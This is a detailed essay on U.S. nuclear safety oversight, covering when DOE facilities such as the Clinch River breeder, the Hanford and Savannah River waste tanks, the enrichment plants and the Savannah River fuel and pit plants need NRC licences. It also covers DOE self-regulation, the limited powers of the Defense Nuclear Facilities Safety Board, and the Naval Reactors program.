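The clearest case for a licence was the Clinch River Breeder Reactor, a plant of about 350 megawatts that the government planned to build near Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The government was to pay for most of it, and TVA was to operate it and put the electricity on its grid. Without section 202, the project could have claimed the exemption for work under contract with DOE. But it met both halves of the first category, because it was a liquid-metal breeder that would supply a utility and was meant to prove that breeders could be commercial.

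ERDA and its partners therefore applied to the NRC for a construction permit in 1975, as a utility would have done. The licensing proceeding stopped in 1977, when President Carter tried to end the project because he feared that a commercial trade in plutonium would help other countries make bombs. The Reagan administration revived the project in 1981. DOE then asked the NRC to let it start clearing the site before the hearings ended. The NRC refused twice before agreeing in August 1982. Congress ended the project in October 1983, mainly because of its cost, which had risen from about $700 million in the official estimate of the early 1970s to about $4 billion.

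Clinch River is one of the few cases in which DOE, as a developer, had to seek permission from the regulator that Congress had split off from DOE's predecessor, and accepted its refusals. The refusals delayed the reactor by months but did not end the project.

Meanwhile, DOE had finished another breeder-type reactor, the Fast Flux Test Facility at Hanford, without an NRC licence. The reactor, which started up in 1980, also used liquid sodium as coolant and a mixture of plutonium and uranium as fuel. It tested fuels and materials and made no electricity, so it was neither part of a utility's system nor a demonstration of a commercial plant. According to Ponangi and Lutz, two other DOE research reactors, at Oak Ridge and in Idaho, have never gone through NRC licensing either.

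### The waste tanks at Hanford and Savannah River

To get plutonium for weapons, workers at Hanford and Savannah River dissolved used reactor fuel in acid and separated the plutonium chemically. The leftover liquid, high-level waste, is intensely radioactive, and some materials in it stay dangerous for thousands of years. The AEC kept it in underground steel tanks, some of which leaked. In 1975 and 1976 Congress gave ERDA money for 22 new tanks, twelve at Hanford and ten at Savannah River, each with a double steel shell inside an underground vault.

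The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, wanted the NRC to license the tanks and set out its case in *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Nuclear Regulatory Commission Licensing* (Cotton and Lash, 1975). ERDA replied that the tanks were only for short-term storage, and the NRC agreed that it had no jurisdiction. NRDC and three other groups sued both agencies.

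Everyone agreed that the waste was high-level and that the tanks were not for research, so the dispute was over whether the tanks had been authorized "for the express purpose of subsequent long-term storage". ERDA had told Congress that it expected to have permanent facilities 15 to 20 years after the tanks were finished. The Senate committee's report on the 1974 Act had described long-term storage as lasting "tens to hundreds of years". NRDC read this as anything over 20 years, and argued that the law covered any tank likely to stay in use for longer than that. It wanted the court to examine whether ERDA could empty the tanks in time.

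Judge Charles Richey ruled against NRDC on this point in May 1978. In *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. Energy Research and Development Administration* (1978), published in the Environmental Law Reporter, he rejected a fixed limit of 20 years. He quoted the NRC's remark that if Congress had wanted an exact number, "it hardly could have chosen a more imprecise means of saying so". More importantly, he held that the words "express purpose" require ERDA to actually intend long-term storage, and that even a likelihood of the waste staying longer was not enough. He also held that the NRC could take ERDA's word about its plans without investigating.

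The appeals court agreed the next year. Tamm (1979), in *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, reasoned that if Congress had wanted licensing to depend on how long the waste would probably stay in a tank, it would have written a very different statute. Neither Congress nor ERDA had authorized these tanks for long-term storage, though it was unclear which of them had to give the authorization.

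Richey's reading of the statute is hard to fault, since "express" is a strong word and NRDC conceded that ERDA was sincere. But the ruling gives agencies a reason to put off planning permanent storage. An agency that designs a permanent store has to apply for a licence, while one with no permanent plan can avoid this by calling its storage temporary. NRDC had pointed out that ERDA had no settled plan for disposing of the waste, which would have to stay where it was until ERDA had one.

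Richey saw part of this problem. He relied on ERDA's promises to tell the NRC at once if its plans changed and to send it a detailed report about ten years after the tanks were finished. He wrote that the NRC could consider whether to license the tanks if ERDA's timetable slipped badly. The timetable did slip, and Hanford did not start turning tank waste into glass until October 2025, beginning with the less radioactive part. The double-shell tanks there still hold waste, and the NRC has never licensed them.

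NRDC did better under environmental law. Tamm's court held that ERDA should have studied safer designs before it settled on the tanks. NRDC's suggestions included thicker steel, electrical protection against corrosion, and wider openings so that workers could remove the waste. But the court would not halt construction, because everyone agreed that the old tanks were leaking and the waste needed somewhere to go. DOE published its study for Savannah River, *EIS-0062*, in April 1980. Its study for Hanford, *Final Environmental Impact Statement*, describes construction of the tanks there as substantially complete. In practice, licensing would have differed mainly in timing, because a licensing board would have considered the design before construction began and could have refused a licence.

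In November 1978, six months after Richey's ruling, Congress told the NRC to study whether its licensing should extend to more of the government's own waste. But two years later it passed a law that barred spending on NRC licensing of any DOE defense activity or facility.

### The 2004 law on tank waste

By the late 1990s DOE planned to empty its tanks and separate out most of the radioactivity, then turn that part into glass and send it to a deep repository. It would mix the rest, which had a much larger volume, with cement and bury it on site. Some sludge at the bottom of the tanks would be too hard to remove, so DOE would fill the tanks with grout and leave them in the ground.

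All this material had started as high-level waste. If it was still high-level waste in law, DOE could not simply leave it there, and a permanent burial site for it looked much more like "long-term storage" than the tanks had in 1978. DOE responded with an internal order that let it reclassify the less radioactive portion. NRDC sued again, and in 2003 a federal judge in Idaho ruled that the order violated the Nuclear Waste Policy Act, the 1982 law on disposing of high-level waste.

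An appeals court later set that ruling aside because NRDC had sued too early, but Congress had already changed the law. Section 3116 of the defense authorization act of October 2004 lets the Secretary of Energy decide, after consulting the NRC, that certain tank waste is not high-level, "notwithstanding" section 202. The waste must not need a deep repository, and DOE must have removed the most radioactive elements as far as is practical. Disposal must meet the NRC's safety standards for low-level waste, and the state must have approved a closure plan or issued a permit. The section applies only to South Carolina and Idaho, so it does not cover Hanford, in Washington State.

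Under this law, the NRC advises DOE before the decision and monitors afterward. If it finds that DOE is not meeting the standards, it must inform DOE, the state and Congress. It cannot refuse permission, set conditions or stop the work. In April 2012 the NRC wrote to DOE that it lacked reasonable assurance that the cemented waste at Savannah River would meet the limit on the public's exposure. DOE did more analysis and kept disposing of waste. At a licensed site, a finding like that could have led to an order.

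This is still more outside scrutiny than the tanks had before, because the NRC's technical reviews are public and the state can enforce its own permit. But the tanks did not need a licence in 1978 because of how ERDA said it intended to use them, and in 2004 Congress let the energy secretary reclassify the waste.

### The enrichment plants

The enrichment plants at Paducah and Portsmouth went in the opposite direction, from DOE's oversight to the NRC's. According to the NRC, it had not regulated them before because a DOE contractor ran them. By the 1980s their main customers were power companies, and DOE was losing business to European suppliers. In the Energy Policy Act of 1992, Congress created the United States Enrichment Corporation to take over the business, with the aim of eventually selling it to investors.

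The corporation started running the plants on July 1, 1993. The government owned all of it at first, but a government corporation is a person under section 11s. The contractor exemption no longer applied because the corporation was enriching uranium for its own account, in plants it leased from DOE, which still owned the land and buildings.

The plants were about forty years old and had not been designed to meet NRC rules. Congress therefore replaced the licence with a "certificate of compliance", as the U.S. Code's *Gaseous diffusion facilities* sets out. The corporation had to apply for one every year at first, and later at least every five years. If a plant did not meet the NRC's standards, DOE drew up a plan to fix it. The certificate gave the NRC some control over how the plants ran without requiring it to decide whether they should have been built there.

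The change took almost four years. DOE oversaw the plants while the NRC wrote its standards and reviewed the first applications. The NRC took over on March 3, 1997, according to its *Notice of Transition of Regulatory Authority Over the U.S. Enrichment Corporation* (1997). After that, DOE remained responsible for portions of both plants and for other work in areas the corporation had not leased.

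Investors bought the corporation in 1998. It stopped enriching uranium at Portsmouth in 2001 and at Paducah in 2013, then returned the buildings to DOE for cleanup, and the NRC's oversight of them ended. Over about twenty years, oversight of these buildings moved from DOE to the NRC and back as the operator changed, though they stood on the same federal land throughout.

### The Savannah River plutonium fuel plant

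When the Cold War ended, the United States had far more plutonium than its weapons program needed. In 2000 it agreed with Russia that each country would dispose of 34 metric tons. DOE planned to mix most of the American share with uranium to make fuel for ordinary power reactors. The reactors would consume part of the plutonium and leave the rest in highly radioactive used fuel, which is very hard to steal or turn back into a weapon.

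DOE chose Savannah River for the fuel plant. Under the four questions, the plant clearly would not have needed a licence before 1998. A contractor would build and run it for DOE on a federal site, using plutonium from the weapons program, and none of the four categories then in section 202 covered a fuel factory.

Congress changed this in October 1998 by adding the fifth category, which is defined by where the fuel will be used, in a commercial reactor that already has an NRC licence. The utilities could not load the new fuel without the NRC's approval, and the NRC would have found it awkward to judge fuel from a factory it had no right to inspect. The amendment also had to set aside the 1980 ban on spending money to license DOE's defense facilities, and it put the plant's workers under the ordinary federal law on workplace safety.

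The contractor applied in 2001, and the NRC authorized construction in March 2005. Citizens' groups challenged the application before an NRC licensing board, which they could not have done at a weapons plant. Construction began in August 2007. The contractor still needed a licence to bring in plutonium and operate, and the NRC's staff finished its safety review for that licence in 2010.

By then the plant had lost its customer. Duke Energy had tested four assemblies of the fuel at its Catawba station in South Carolina, but it let its contract lapse in 2008, and no other utility signed one. DOE's cost estimate for the plant rose from $4.8 billion in 2007 to about $17 billion in 2016, with completion in 2048, although the contractor disputed the later estimate. DOE cancelled the project in October 2018 after spending more than $5 billion, and the NRC ended the construction authorization early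 the next year, having never issued the operating licence.

In May 2018 the NNSA and the Defense Department had already recommended converting the building to make plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear warheads. The goal was at least 50 pits a year at Savannah River and at least 30 at Los Alamos by 2030. By 2021 the NNSA expected to finish the Savannah River plant between 2032 and 2035.

The pit plant needs no NRC licence, even though a DOE contractor will handle plutonium there, on the same federal land and in a building built under an NRC authorization. The fifth category covers only plants whose "express purpose" is to make commercial reactor fuel, so the exemption for DOE's contractors applies again. DOE will judge the plant's safety under its own rules, and nobody will be able to ask for an NRC hearing.

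Plutonium that escapes from a weapons plant is as dangerous to breathe in as plutonium that escapes from a fuel plant. The plutonium metal used in pits can also catch fire in air, while the oxide used in reactor fuel cannot. The reasons to treat the two plants differently have little to do with the risk to people nearby. Pit designs are secret, which would make a public hearing difficult, and the NRC has no experience with warheads.

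### What decides a case

| Facility | Product or use | NRC's role | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinch River breeder | Electricity for TVA | Licence required | Commercial demonstration |
| Fast Flux Test Facility | Tests of fuel and materials | None required | Research |
| 22 waste tanks | Waste from weapons work | None required | ERDA's stated plans |
| Three Mile Island fuel store in Idaho | Damaged fuel from a power station | Licence | Origin of the material |
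| Enrichment plants, from 1997 | Fuel for utilities | Certificate | A new operator, by act of Congress |
| Savannah River fuel plant | Fuel for utilities | Licence required | Customer, by act of Congress |
| Savannah River pit plant | Warhead cores | None required | Weapons purpose |

Ownership explains little about which facilities need a licence, because the federal government owned, or would have owned, every facility in the table. It matters mainly because the contractor exemption is easy to claim at a federal site, though Congress can remove that exemption, as it did for the fuel plant.

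The customer is a better guide to whether a facility needs a licence. The NRC had a role wherever a plant's product was going to a utility, while the military did not need an NRC licence unless it chose to have one, as at Eielson. This fits the Senate committee's wish to prepare the NRC for commercial technology. It also means that the public gets an outside regulator when the government supplies a market, but usually not when it supplies itself.

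The material matters less than one might expect, and mostly because of its legal category. High-level waste from a licensed reactor must go to a licensed storage facility, while much the same waste from a weapons reactor can be kept in an unlicensed tank for decades. None of the four questions is about how much harm an accident could do.

The remaining test is a facility's purpose, so the outcome depends heavily on who gets to state it. Congress wrote the purpose of the two Savannah River plants into the statute, and it was easy to tell reactor fuel from warhead cores. For the waste tanks, the courts accepted the purpose stated by the agency that wanted to avoid a licence, and the NRC had no duty to check it.

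## Weapons plants under the Energy Department's own safety rules

ERDA replaced the AEC as both owner and safety regulator of the weapons plants. According to Buck, ERDA had one assistant administrator for environment and safety and another for national security, which gave the two jobs equal formal rank. Both reported to the administrator, Robert Seamans, who was also responsible for producing the warheads.

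The system worked much the same way under ERDA and, from 1977, under DOE. Headquarters wrote safety directives, which DOE calls orders. An order bound a contractor only if DOE put it in the contract, and a field office near the plant checked whether the contractor obeyed it. Each year the president approved a plan for the weapons stockpile, headquarters turned it into production targets, and the same field office had to make sure the plant met them. The office also graded the contractor for an annual bonus. The government paid the contractor's costs and covered its liability for a nuclear accident. Until 1988 DOE had no power to fine a contractor for breaking a nuclear safety rule.

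A field manager could count finished warhead parts every month, but a neglected safety system might cause no trouble for years. DOE also lacked staff who could judge the plants independently. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, it asked the National Academy of Sciences to review its largest reactors. The academy's committee, led by Richard Meserve, reported in 1987 that DOE relied almost entirely on its contractors to find safety problems and propose remedies, partly because the contractors had more technical expertise.

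### What came to light in the 1980s

In February 1986, under pressure from local citizens and reporters, DOE released 19,000 pages of records from Hanford. Later studies estimated that the plutonium plants there had released over 700,000 curies of radioactive iodine in the 1940s and 1950s, compared with fewer than 20 from Three Mile Island. The iodine settled on pasture and reached people through milk. In December 1949, the plant's operators deliberately released about 8,000 curies without warning nearby residents, in a secret experiment to help the Air Force detect Soviet plutonium plants. Hanford also has 177 underground waste tanks, and 67 of the older ones have leaked or probably leaked, losing about a million gallons in total.

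At Savannah River, the safety problems were in the reactors. In August 1988, operators restarting one reactor saw a power surge they could not explain but kept the reactor running for days. At a congressional hearing the next month, members presented a 1985 memorandum by a Du Pont engineer listing 30 serious reactor incidents since 1957, including one in which a metal rod had melted and contaminated a room. Senior DOE officials in Washington said they had never heard of most of the incidents. Du Pont replied that it had told the government's office at the site. By the end of 1988, DOE had shut down all the site's reactors, leaving the United States with no source of new tritium.

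Rocky Flats, near Denver, shaped plutonium into pits for warheads. In June 1989 dozens of agents from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) raided the plant for evidence of illegal waste disposal. DOE stopped plutonium work there that November. Inspectors later estimated that the exhaust ducts held about 28 kilograms of stray plutonium, enough for several bombs. In 1992 the contractor, Rockwell, pleaded guilty to ten environmental crimes and paid an $18.5 million fine.

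The agents could raid Rocky Flats because a court had already limited DOE's power to regulate itself. In 1984 a federal judge in Tennessee ruled that DOE's weapons plant at Oak Ridge had to obey the federal hazardous waste law, which EPA and the states enforce. DOE had argued that the Atomic Energy Act exempted its plants from that law. The ruling gave EPA and the states authority over solvents and other chemicals, including those mixed with radioactive waste, but not over plutonium or the design and operation of reactors.

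Estimates of the cleanup cost have grown. In July 1988 the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, said that repairing, modernizing and cleaning up the weapons complex would cost more than $100 billion. In 1995 DOE estimated that cleanup alone would cost about $230 billion over 75 years. Its current estimate, from April 2025, is $364 billion to $589 billion for Hanford alone. The main exception is Rocky Flats, where DOE expected in the mid-1990s to spend more than $35 billion. The contractor finished in 2005 for about $7 billion, partly because DOE had agreed to leave some contamination deep underground.

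Only part of this damage can be blamed on Congress's 1974 decision. Most of Hanford's iodine releases and many of its leaks happened before 1975, when wartime haste and Cold War secrecy mattered more than any division between agencies. The reactors are better evidence of the split's effects. During the 1980s, utilities had to satisfy the NRC, which demanded many changes after Three Mile Island, while DOE was still running production reactors at Savannah River and Hanford without the strong containment buildings required at commercial plants.

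### A board that can recommend but not order

Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) on September 29, 1988, the day before the hearing on Savannah River. *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Sosson, 2026), a presentation by a DOE official, attributes the Board's creation to growing concern about how well DOE was protecting workers and the public. Congress has since written into the Board's mission that it advises the Energy Secretary as "operator and regulator" of the plants, openly accepting that he holds both roles.

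The Board covers DOE's reactors and plants that serve national security, and most of its nuclear waste storage sites. Congress excluded the naval reactor program and the transport of nuclear weapons and materials. The Board judges whether workers are taking warheads apart safely, and may see any weapons information it needs for that, but it does not judge the safety of the warheads themselves.

Under the U.S. Code, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board reviews the design of a new plant before construction, stations inspectors at sites, holds hearings and issues subpoenas. It can also make binding demands for reports from the Secretary of Energy. But it does not issue licences or impose fines, and it may not delay construction.

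Congress laid down a procedure for the Board's formal recommendations in the U.S. Code's *Responsibilities of Secretary of Energy*:

1. The Board sends the Secretary a draft, and he has 30 days to comment.
2. It then sends and publishes the final version. The Secretary has 45 days to accept or reject it in writing, and the Board may allow him 45 more.
3. If he rejects any of it, the Board must reaffirm or revise it. He then has 30 days to make a final decision, which he must publish with his reasons and send to six congressional committees.
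4. If he accepts, he owes the Board a plan within 90 days and should carry it out within a year, or explain the delay to Congress.

If the Board finds an imminent or severe threat, the president decides instead of the Secretary. The Secretary can also set aside a recommendation he has accepted if he reports to the president and Congress that carrying it out is impracticable for budget reasons or would affect his ability to meet the year's stockpile requirements. This exception helps explain why the Board can only advise. A regulator able to close a plant could have stopped warhead production, and Congress wanted the officials responsible for the arsenal to keep that decision.

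The Board's public advice still had some influence. DOE largely accepted its formal recommendations for three decades, and one from 1995 led the department to adopt a common system for planning hazardous work at all its sites.

### The attempt at external regulation

In January 1995 Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary asked an advisory committee whether DOE should give up regulating itself. Its chairmen were John Ahearne, who had led the NRC, and Gerard Scannell, who had led the federal workplace safety agency. That December the committee recommended that outside bodies regulate essentially all aspects of safety at DOE's nuclear facilities. Either the NRC or a strengthened Board could regulate nuclear safety, while other agencies handled ordinary workplace hazards. A year later O'Leary chose the NRC and proposed a ten-year transfer that would have reached the weapons program last.

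Her successor, Federico Peña, wanted to test the idea first. Under an agreement of November 1997, NRC staff inspected DOE facilities as if they held licences, but with no power to enforce anything. The agencies had planned six to ten pilots but completed three:

- Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, which used accelerators and fairly small amounts of radioactive material.
- A center at Oak Ridge where workers behind thick shielding made rare radioactive elements for research and industry.
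- A pool at Savannah River that stored used fuel from research reactors.

The NRC concluded that it could regulate all three pilot facilities under its existing framework, with few changes to the buildings or the way people worked. DOE concluded from the same pilots that the benefits did not clearly outweigh the costs. In February 1999, Secretary Bill Richardson told Congress that DOE would not seek external regulation.

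DOE argued that bringing old buildings up to NRC standards could be very expensive. Agencies would also have to decide whether DOE or its contractor should hold the licence, and a new regulator would add another layer of inspection, since DOE would still need its own safety staff. Secrecy was a further concern at the weapons plants. In a 1998 report to Congress, the Board made a similar case against outside regulation of defense facilities, though the new regulator would probably have replaced the Board.

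Secrecy is the weakest of these objections. The NRC already licensed private factories in Tennessee and Virginia that made Navy reactor fuel of secret design from highly enriched uranium, and its rules allow closed hearings for people with security clearances. Duplication is a real drawback, but every utility also keeps its own safety staff, and DOE could have cut some of its inspectors. The cost objection was reasonable for plants like Pantex in Texas, where workers assemble and dismantle warheads in Cold War buildings. But the three pilots covered only easier sites, none of them like Pantex, and DOE stopped before finding out what regulating the harder ones would cost.

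### The National Nuclear Security Administration

Congress did reorganize the weapons program later that year, but its reason was spying. In May 1999 a House committee led by Christopher Cox reported that China had stolen American warhead designs. Suspicion had fallen on Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist who had copied secret weapons codes onto tapes. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage, and he eventually pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling information. In June a presidential panel under former senator Warren Rudman called DOE "a dysfunctional bureaucracy that has proven it is incapable of reforming itself".

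The panel wanted the weapons program to have its own chain of command, inside or outside DOE. In October 1999 Congress created the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) inside DOE. Its administrator reports to the Secretary or deputy secretary, and no other DOE official may give orders to its staff or contractors. The administrator can also set NNSA-specific policies unless the Secretary disapproves.

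The reform had little to do with safety, but its new chain of command affected safety oversight. DOE's central safety offices still write rules and inspect NNSA plants, but they cannot give orders to anyone there. If DOE's enforcement office finds that an NNSA contractor has broken a nuclear safety rule, it makes a recommendation to the NNSA administrator, who decides whether to issue the violation notice. The official responsible for producing warheads thus also decides whether to penalize the companies that make them. The Board continued to oversee the NNSA's plants.

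### One recommendation from start to finish

The Savannah River Site still fills the tritium containers used in warheads. On June 11, 2019, the Board sent DOE Recommendation 2019-2, warning that an accident there could expose many people to enough radiation to cause acute sickness or death. The Board asked for stronger controls against such doses and better safety management (Federal Register, 2020). It was particularly concerned about workers elsewhere on the site, because a fire started by an earthquake could release a large amount of tritium near them.

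DOE asked for 45 more days and rejected the recommendation on September 10. *In Troubling Move, DOE for First Time Rejects Safety Board Recommendation* (2019), by SRS Watch, a local group critical of the site, calls this the first rejection in the Board's history. DOE officials briefed the Board in October. On December 5 the DNFSB (2019) reaffirmed its recommendation, noting that the officials had offered no substantive new information and had not disputed its technical analysis.

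The NNSA administrator, acting for the Secretary, issued the final decision on January 3, 2020. In its report to Congress, the Department of Energy (DOE) defended its existing controls and said that a new safety analysis was nearly complete. It also planned to replace an old building with one designed to withstand earthquakes. DOE published the decision on June 11, exactly a year after the Board had sent the recommendation. Two weeks later, the Board sent DOE a staff assessment that criticized the steps DOE was taking (SRS Watch, 2020).

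The Exchange Monitor, a trade publication, noted that Congress could not make DOE accept a recommendation it had rejected. Congress could still have passed a law or attached conditions to the site's budget, but either would have taken far more effort than an order from a regulator. DOE had reasons for its position, since it was working on the problem and a new building would probably help more than repairs to an old one. But the new building did not exist yet, and a licensing agency could have limited the amount of tritium in the old building until that one was built.

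In October 2023 the Board resorted to its power to demand reports and required DOE to describe its progress each year. DOE missed the April 4, 2026, deadline for its report and gave no explanation.

### The Board in 2026

The Board should have five members, whom the president appoints with the Senate's consent. Since Thomas Summers finished his second term in October 2025, it has had only one, Patricia Lee, according to Nuclear News's *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025). Lee's term ends in October 2027. A 2019 law bars most members from staying on after their terms while awaiting a successor, according to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025).

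The Board needs three members for a quorum. After a year without one, it can no longer issue formal recommendations and can offer little more than informal advice, according to a GAO finding reported by The Spokesman-Review. That year ended in January 2026, so the procedure DOE had to follow on tritium is unavailable for any new hazard. The Board's staff still inspect plants, and Summers delegated the power to require reports from DOE to senior staff before he left, according to the Exchange Monitor.

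DOE has also begun to limit what those staff can see. On March 10, 2026, Sosson and another senior official told field offices not to give the Board draft safety rules or internal deliberations. If a request might fall outside the Board's authority, field offices were to withhold the information and refer the request to headquarters. The officials stressed that the Board was advisory and had no authority over non-nuclear or non-defense work, and said that DOE had to protect the confidentiality of advice to the Secretary and the president.

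In a letter that April, the DNFSB (2026) replied that Congress had already settled most of this. The law entitles it to whatever information "the Board considers necessary", and the Secretary may deny it only to people who lack a clearance or do not need the information for their duties. DOE had tried similar limits in 2018, and Congress responded by tightening the law. The 2019 amendment forbids the Board to publish "deliberative process information" that DOE gives it, which would make little sense if DOE never had to hand any over. The Board has the better reading of the law. DOE is right that some buildings are outside the Board's authority, but the memorandum lets DOE decide which ones.

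In its July report to Congress, the DNFSB (2026) called these access problems the most significant in its history and listed eight outright refusals in six months. The NNSA had permanently exempted an existing storage area and a planned storage project at Pantex from DOE's basic nuclear safety requirements, and would not show the Board the technical reviews behind the exemptions. The Board also had to abandon a review of the electrical testers that Pantex uses on nuclear explosives, where a stray current could be dangerous. Neugeboren (2026) reported in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* that the Board lost access to schedules of hazardous work and to operating databases in Nevada, where the NNSA conducts plutonium experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion.

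DOE still gives the Board typically over 3,000 documents a year, according to Sosson, and the Board has inspectors based at five sites. But the Board is losing access while DOE is pushing for more warheads. Defense Daily reported that in August 2025 DOE's deputy secretary wrote that he was "increasingly concerned" about the NNSA's ability to deliver on weapons production. That month the acting NNSA administrator set up a team to speed up pit production, and its assignments included reducing some safety requirements. In June 2026 a fire broke out at Los Alamos, which makes the pits, in a glove box, a sealed cabinet for handling plutonium. The Board counts it as the fourth preventable fire of this kind since 2023, according to *Federal safety board raises concerns about glove box fire at Los Alamos* (Horwath, 2026). Most glove boxes in the building lack the automatic fire suppression that the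 rules require.

DOE can also change many of the rules itself. On August 13, 2026, it announced Project Velocity, which revised 46 of its directives for laboratories and weapons plants and cancelled four. DOE says the changes will hold contractors to results instead of procedures. Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur, senior Democrats on the committees that fund DOE, fear that the changes weaken safety protections and end standard reporting of accidents and injuries. In a November letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), they asked DOE's acting inspector general to find out whether contractors had helped write the new rules.

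## Naval Reactors: a program exempt from licensing

Naval Reactors, officially the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program, is the strongest case for letting a security agency regulate its own dangerous technology. It is part of the NNSA, as are the weapons plants, whose record is evidence against self-regulation. The program designs the reactors in the Navy's submarines and aircraft carriers, writes their safety rules and enforces those rules itself. It needs no NRC licence, and none of its reactors is known to have melted down.

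At the end of 2025 the Navy operated 69 nuclear submarines, 12 nuclear carriers and three moored training ships, according to one of the program's yearly reports, *Environmental Monitoring and Disposal of Radioactive Wastes from U.S. Naval Nuclear-Powered Ships* (Mueller, Blackburn and Gellender, 2026). In its overview, the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program (2025) counted 97 reactors in December 2024, about as many as all American utilities operate combined.

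### The exemption and the executive order

The ships' reactors fall under the military exemption in sections 91 and 110 of the Atomic Energy Act, and the program's test and training reactors on shore fall under DOE's own exemption. Neither exemption put anyone outside the program in charge of safety, so the program's head was responsible for it. Hyman Rickover, a naval engineer, held that position for more than 33 years, starting in 1948, while serving in both the Navy and the AEC and then its successors.

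Rickover retired on January 31, 1982, according to the *History of Naval Reactors* by NR-HA, a private historical association. The next day, President Reagan signed Executive Order 12344 to preserve the "basic structure, policies, and practices" of the program. The order puts a single director in charge of both the Navy and DOE halves of the program (Reagan Library, 1982). The director may be a civilian or a naval officer but must have technical experience in naval nuclear propulsion. The term is eight years, but the Navy and energy secretaries can agree to shorten or extend it. In each department, the director is responsible for reactor safety, including "prescribing and enforcing standards and regulations" to protect workers, operators and the public.

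That last power makes the director a regulator. Houston (2024), the current director, called the program's supervision of its own work "regulatory oversight" in a statement to a Senate committee.

A president can normally cancel a predecessor's executive order, but in 1984 Congress provided that this one "shall remain in force until changed by law", according to the U.S. Code. The 1999 law that created the NNSA made the director one of the agency's deputy administrators. He reports to the energy secretary through the NNSA's head but has direct access to the secretary, according to OpenJurist's *50 USC 2406*. In December 2025 Congress put the 1984 rule into the part of the code on the armed forces (the text is in Counsel Stack's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program*).

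The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board also may not oversee any facility or activity that the order covers, and DOE's nuclear safety rules make the same exception. So the program is outside the jurisdiction of the NRC, the Board and DOE's own safety enforcement.

Ordinary environmental law still applies on shore. EPA and state officials inspect the program's laboratories for air pollution, water pollution and hazardous waste. In 1993 a federal judge stopped shipments of used naval fuel to Idaho until the government had studied their environmental effects. Idaho settled with the Navy and DOE in 1995. The settlement set a 2035 deadline for removing used fuel, but Idaho later relaxed it for some naval fuel.

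### From design to disposal

The director is responsible for each reactor from initial research to disposal. Headquarters engineers make all the major technical decisions and set the specifications, and their representatives work inside the laboratories, shipyards and main contractors. Two laboratories, Bettis in Pittsburgh and Knolls in Schenectady, New York, work only on naval propulsion and together employ nearly 8,000 people. When a ship retires, the program removes the fuel and sends the sealed reactor compartment to Hanford for burial.

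Some directors serve less or more than the eight-year term. John Richardson left in 2015 after three years to become the Navy's top officer, and his successor, James Caldwell, stayed until 2024. Even so, the program has had only eight directors since 1948.

The program also chooses and trains the people who run its reactors. Rickover interviewed every officer candidate himself, over the objections of senior admirals who thought good grades should be enough. Before joining a ship, operators now spend 24 weeks in a classroom course and another 24 training on a working reactor.

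A ship's captain commands the ship, but he has to run its reactor by the program's rules. Rickover (1979), in *Statement of Admiral H. G. Rickover, USN*, explained to a House subcommittee how a new or refueled ship got permission to start its reactor:

1. Four to six weeks beforehand, at least four people from headquarters spent several days questioning the crew, watching drills and inspecting the ship. Their leader recommended a pass or a fail.
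2. Just before startup, the shipyard's commander or the Navy's supervisor there asked headquarters for permission.
3. Rickover personally authorized the first chain reaction and the later tests at power.

After that, an examining board inspected each ship every year. Captains had to report every malfunction and departure from procedure directly to Rickover, who said he read all the reports. His field representatives watched crews at work, often at night, for at least two hours at a time, because by then the crew would have stopped performing for the visitor.

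Rickover called the examining boards "outside" and "independent". They belonged to the Atlantic and Pacific fleet commanders, so they were outside both the ship and his headquarters, but his program had trained every officer on them.

The program is therefore only partly self-regulating. The pressure to keep ships at sea comes mainly from fleet commanders, who do not control the reactor rules, and Naval Reactors polices their crews much as an outside regulator would. But Naval Reactors also decides whether the reactors it develops are safe enough.

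### Rickover's principles

Rickover testified on May 24, 1979, eight weeks after the accident at Three Mile Island. He declined to pass judgment on the accident because the facts were not all in. He also warned the subcommittee against looking for a gimmick. An admiral whose conventional ships kept breaking down had once asked him for a copy of a single procedure, and it had not helped. Rickover then set out his approach in this order:

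1. Technical competence. The people who make the decisions must understand the technology in detail. Rickover took good engineers and made them into managers.
2. Responsibility. One person must answer for the whole program, because shared responsibility "really means that no one is responsible".
3. Facing the facts. Leaders must "resist the human inclination to hope that things will work out", and must stop and redesign when the evidence calls for it, whatever the cost or delay.
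4. Conservative design. Engineers should plan for the worst credible circumstances, using ordinary water as coolant, familiar materials, simple systems and backup components. The plant should be able to ride out expected disturbances before an operator does anything.
5. Training. He considered it "at least as important as any other element".
6. Allowing for mistakes. People and machines will both fail, and the other measures have to keep the reactor safe when they do.

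He gave radiation shielding as an example of resisting pressure. Removing 100 tons of it from a typical submarine would have made the boat only 2 percent lighter and raised the crew's exposure tenfold, so he refused.

The second principle is the best argument against giving the program an outside regulator. If the NRC had to approve each reactor, a director could blame the NRC for a bad one. But licensing does not have to shift responsibility, since a utility remains responsible for its plant after the NRC approves it. Rickover also worked for a civilian agency as well as the Navy, which gave him some protection from admirals who wanted smaller, lighter or cheaper reactors. He told the subcommittee that Congress, the AEC and its successors had supported him consistently, and that the Navy and the Defense Department had not.

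### Advice from the civilian regulator

Rickover's list of safeguards included independent reviews by the NRC and its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. The practice went back to the AEC. For a new type of ship reactor, the program submits a safety analysis of the design, and the NRC's staff and the committee respond with their conclusions and any recommendations. Much of the material is secret.

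The NRC's advice does not bind the Naval Reactors program. The NRC does not license the program's reactors, so it cannot attach conditions or keep a ship in port. The program's director decides how to respond to its recommendations.

The AEC's advisers had more leverage. Around 1950 they worried about a sodium-cooled submarine reactor that General Electric planned to test at West Milton, New York, within about 20 miles of Schenectady. General Electric put the reactor inside a steel sphere 225 feet across to contain an accident. The advisers could not give orders, but they reported to the AEC's commissioners, who owned the project and could have refused the site. When Congress split the AEC, it moved the advisers to the NRC and the naval program to ERDA. The advisers became more independent of the program, but they no longer reported to anyone who could overrule it.

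### The safety record

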